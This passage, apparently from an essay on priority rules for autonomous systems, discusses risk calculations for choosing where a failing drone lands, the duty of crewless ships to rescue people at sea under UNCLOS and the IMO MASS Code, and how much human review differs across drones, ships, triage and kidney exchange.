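European rules address the danger of a drone failing over a city, for example by losing a motor, mainly by keeping people out of the way beforehand. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes that the EU's aviation safety agency allows only drones under 250 g to fly over people, and never over crowds. Riskier operations go through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In the version the paper describes, flying a drone up to 1 m across over a closed-off area is ground risk class 1, and flying it over a crowd and out of the pilot's sight is class 8. Operators can lower the class by keeping people away, softening the impact or preparing an emergency plan. The current version grades most flights by population density instead, and its target is fewer than one death on the ground per million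 flight hours.

SORA determines whether the drone may take off, but the drone's designers still have to decide where it should come down if it fails. The natural order is to protect people on the ground first, then property, then the drone, which has nobody on board. Some planners, such as the one in *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026), calculate separate scores for harm to people and harm to property.

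*Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) estimates the risk to people by multiplying the probability of a failure, the number of people in the crash area, and each person's chance of dying. The crash area is a circle as wide as the drone is long, and the number of people in it is its area multiplied by the population density. A harder impact raises the chance of death, while trees and buildings lower it.

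Suppose a drone 1 m long can't land softly but can still steer towards one of three places. Its crash area is π × 1²/4, or 0.79 m². The densities and chances of death are invented.

| Place | People per m² | People in the crash area | Chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy square | 0.2 | 0.157 | 50% | 0.079 |
| Car park | 0.005 | 0.0039 | 50% | 0.0020 |
| Wooded park | 0.01 | 0.0079 | 10% | 0.0008 |

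The wooded park is safest, although it has twice as many people per square metre as the car park. If such a failure happened once every 10,000 flight hours, a drone that always came down in the square would cause about 8 deaths per million flight hours, which is far above the target, compared with about 0.08 in the wooded park.

Now suppose the trees would destroy the drone, which cost $20,000, while the car park would leave it repairable. Choosing the car park adds 0.0012 expected deaths, worth about $17,000 at the official American value of preventing a death. An operator who only added up costs would choose the car park, endangering strangers to save his own equipment. A rule that puts people first forbids this. It also avoids the problem that kept the car parked, because a failing drone can't stay in the air and some risk is unavoidable. Population estimates are rough, so a sensible rule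 would treat places close to the lowest risk as tied, then choose between them by property damage first and the loss of the drone second.

The formula underestimates the danger. People are about half a metre wide, so the drone can hit someone whose centre is 25 cm outside the circle. Allowing for this raises the area from 0.79 to 1.77 m² and more than doubles every figure in the last column. Average densities also hide crowds, since a football stadium may be given the same density as the rest of its district. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) tries to fix this by giving a model satellite images and facts such as the time and whether there is a match nearby. By the paper's own account, the model runs in the cloud and takes time to respond, which is a serious drawback for a falling drone.

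Tests of such systems are at an early stage. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) found its method safer than landing at random, a low bar. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a drone guided by a vision-language model landed safely in 15 of 20 trials, always on an open rooftop. Two of the failures ended on cluttered roofs and two on a highway. In the fifth, the model misidentified pipes as birds and rejected a clear roof to protect them, until the system ran out of attempts and forced a landing. Ranking people above animals would not have been enough to prevent this. The model also needed to account for how each rejected site brings the drone closer to landing wherever it happens to be.

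### Crewless ships and people in distress

The law of the sea already contains a priority rule. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Halog quotes in *(No) Help in Sight?*, requires countries to make the master of a ship assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea. A master who learns that people are in distress must go to their rescue as fast as possible. He need not seriously endanger the ship, crew or passengers, or make a journey that nobody could reasonably expect of him, such as a detour of several days when other ships are closer. The duty applies equally to people of any origin, and delay or lost profit does not excuse a master from it.

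A ship without a crew has nobody to throw a line or treat the injured, so some lawyers conclude that very little can reasonably be expected of it. Halog replies that a duty to rescue implies a duty to prepare for rescue, and that the difficulty is mostly cost. Builders could fit equipment that lets people climb aboard unaided, and a shelter with food, water and basic medical supplies. The ship could then take them to port. This seems right for people who can still climb, but someone unconscious in cold water needs another person's help, so the ship would also have to call for help and stay close by.

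The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has largely taken Halog's side. IMO (2026) announced on 21 May that it had adopted its first code for autonomous ships. The code took effect on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, but CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that it will remain voluntary for at least two years. Under the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, each ship should have a rescue plan and equipment that works without a crew. It should be able to shelter the people it picks up until they reach a place of safety, and let them talk to the control centre on shore. A human master remains responsible for the ship, however automated it is, and should have the means to intervene.

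The code is much less clear about which harm to avoid first. When something fails, the ship should avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, but the code doesn't rank them. A manoeuvre to avoid a collision should not create an "intolerable risk" to the ship itself, other ships or the marine environment. This list leaves out human life. The code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives a programmer little guidance.

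The exception for serious danger also needs rethinking for ships without a crew. Danger to an ordinary ship endangers its crew, but on an empty ship the exception could let the master leave people in the water to protect the hull and cargo. A designer who puts life first should therefore accept more danger to an empty ship than to a crewed one, but not enough to sink it, because the people it rescues will need the ship and its fuel could pollute the sea.

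The duty also does not determine whom to rescue first. Suppose a ship learns of one swimmer nearby and six people in a life raft further away. Going to the raft first would cut the swimmer's chance of survival from 80% to 10%, while going to the swimmer first would cut the chance of each person in the raft from 98% to 95%. With these invented figures, the ship can expect 6.5 survivors if it starts with the swimmer and about 6.0 if it starts with the raft. A rule that sent it to the larger group first would lead to more deaths here. As in triage, the order should depend on how much waiting reduces each person's chance of survival.

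### How the cases differ

The table compares a self-driving car with the other four. The times are rough.

| System | Time to decide | Certainty about outcomes | Are the people identified? | Can a human review the choice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Fractions of a second to seconds | Low | No | Hardly ever |
| Failing drone | Seconds to minutes | Low | No | Rarely |
| Battlefield triage | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | Yes, they are in front of the medic | Yes, if the medic has time |
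| Crewless ship | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Partly, often by number and position | Yes, while the connection works |
| Kidney exchange | Hours to days | High for the number of matches, lower for whether each goes ahead | Yes, by medical file | Yes, but not the whole calculation |

The less time a system has to decide, the more of its priority rule designers must write in advance. For a car or a drone, they must write the whole rule, including how to break ties. For a ship, they can let the master choose between the swimmer and the raft, as long as the ship presents the survival estimates clearly.

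Knowing more about people allows better decisions but also makes discrimination easier. A self-driving car can only estimate a pedestrian's age, while a kidney exchange has records of each patient's age and alcohol use. Rules about which facts a system may use therefore matter most where it has the best data.

Human review also helps less than the last column suggests. A medic with ten casualties may accept whatever the system recommends. A transplant official can question the weights, but no human could search thousands of possible trades to check that the algorithm found the largest matching. If a ship loses its connection beside a life raft, no master can decide whether it stops, so its designers have to decide beforehand.
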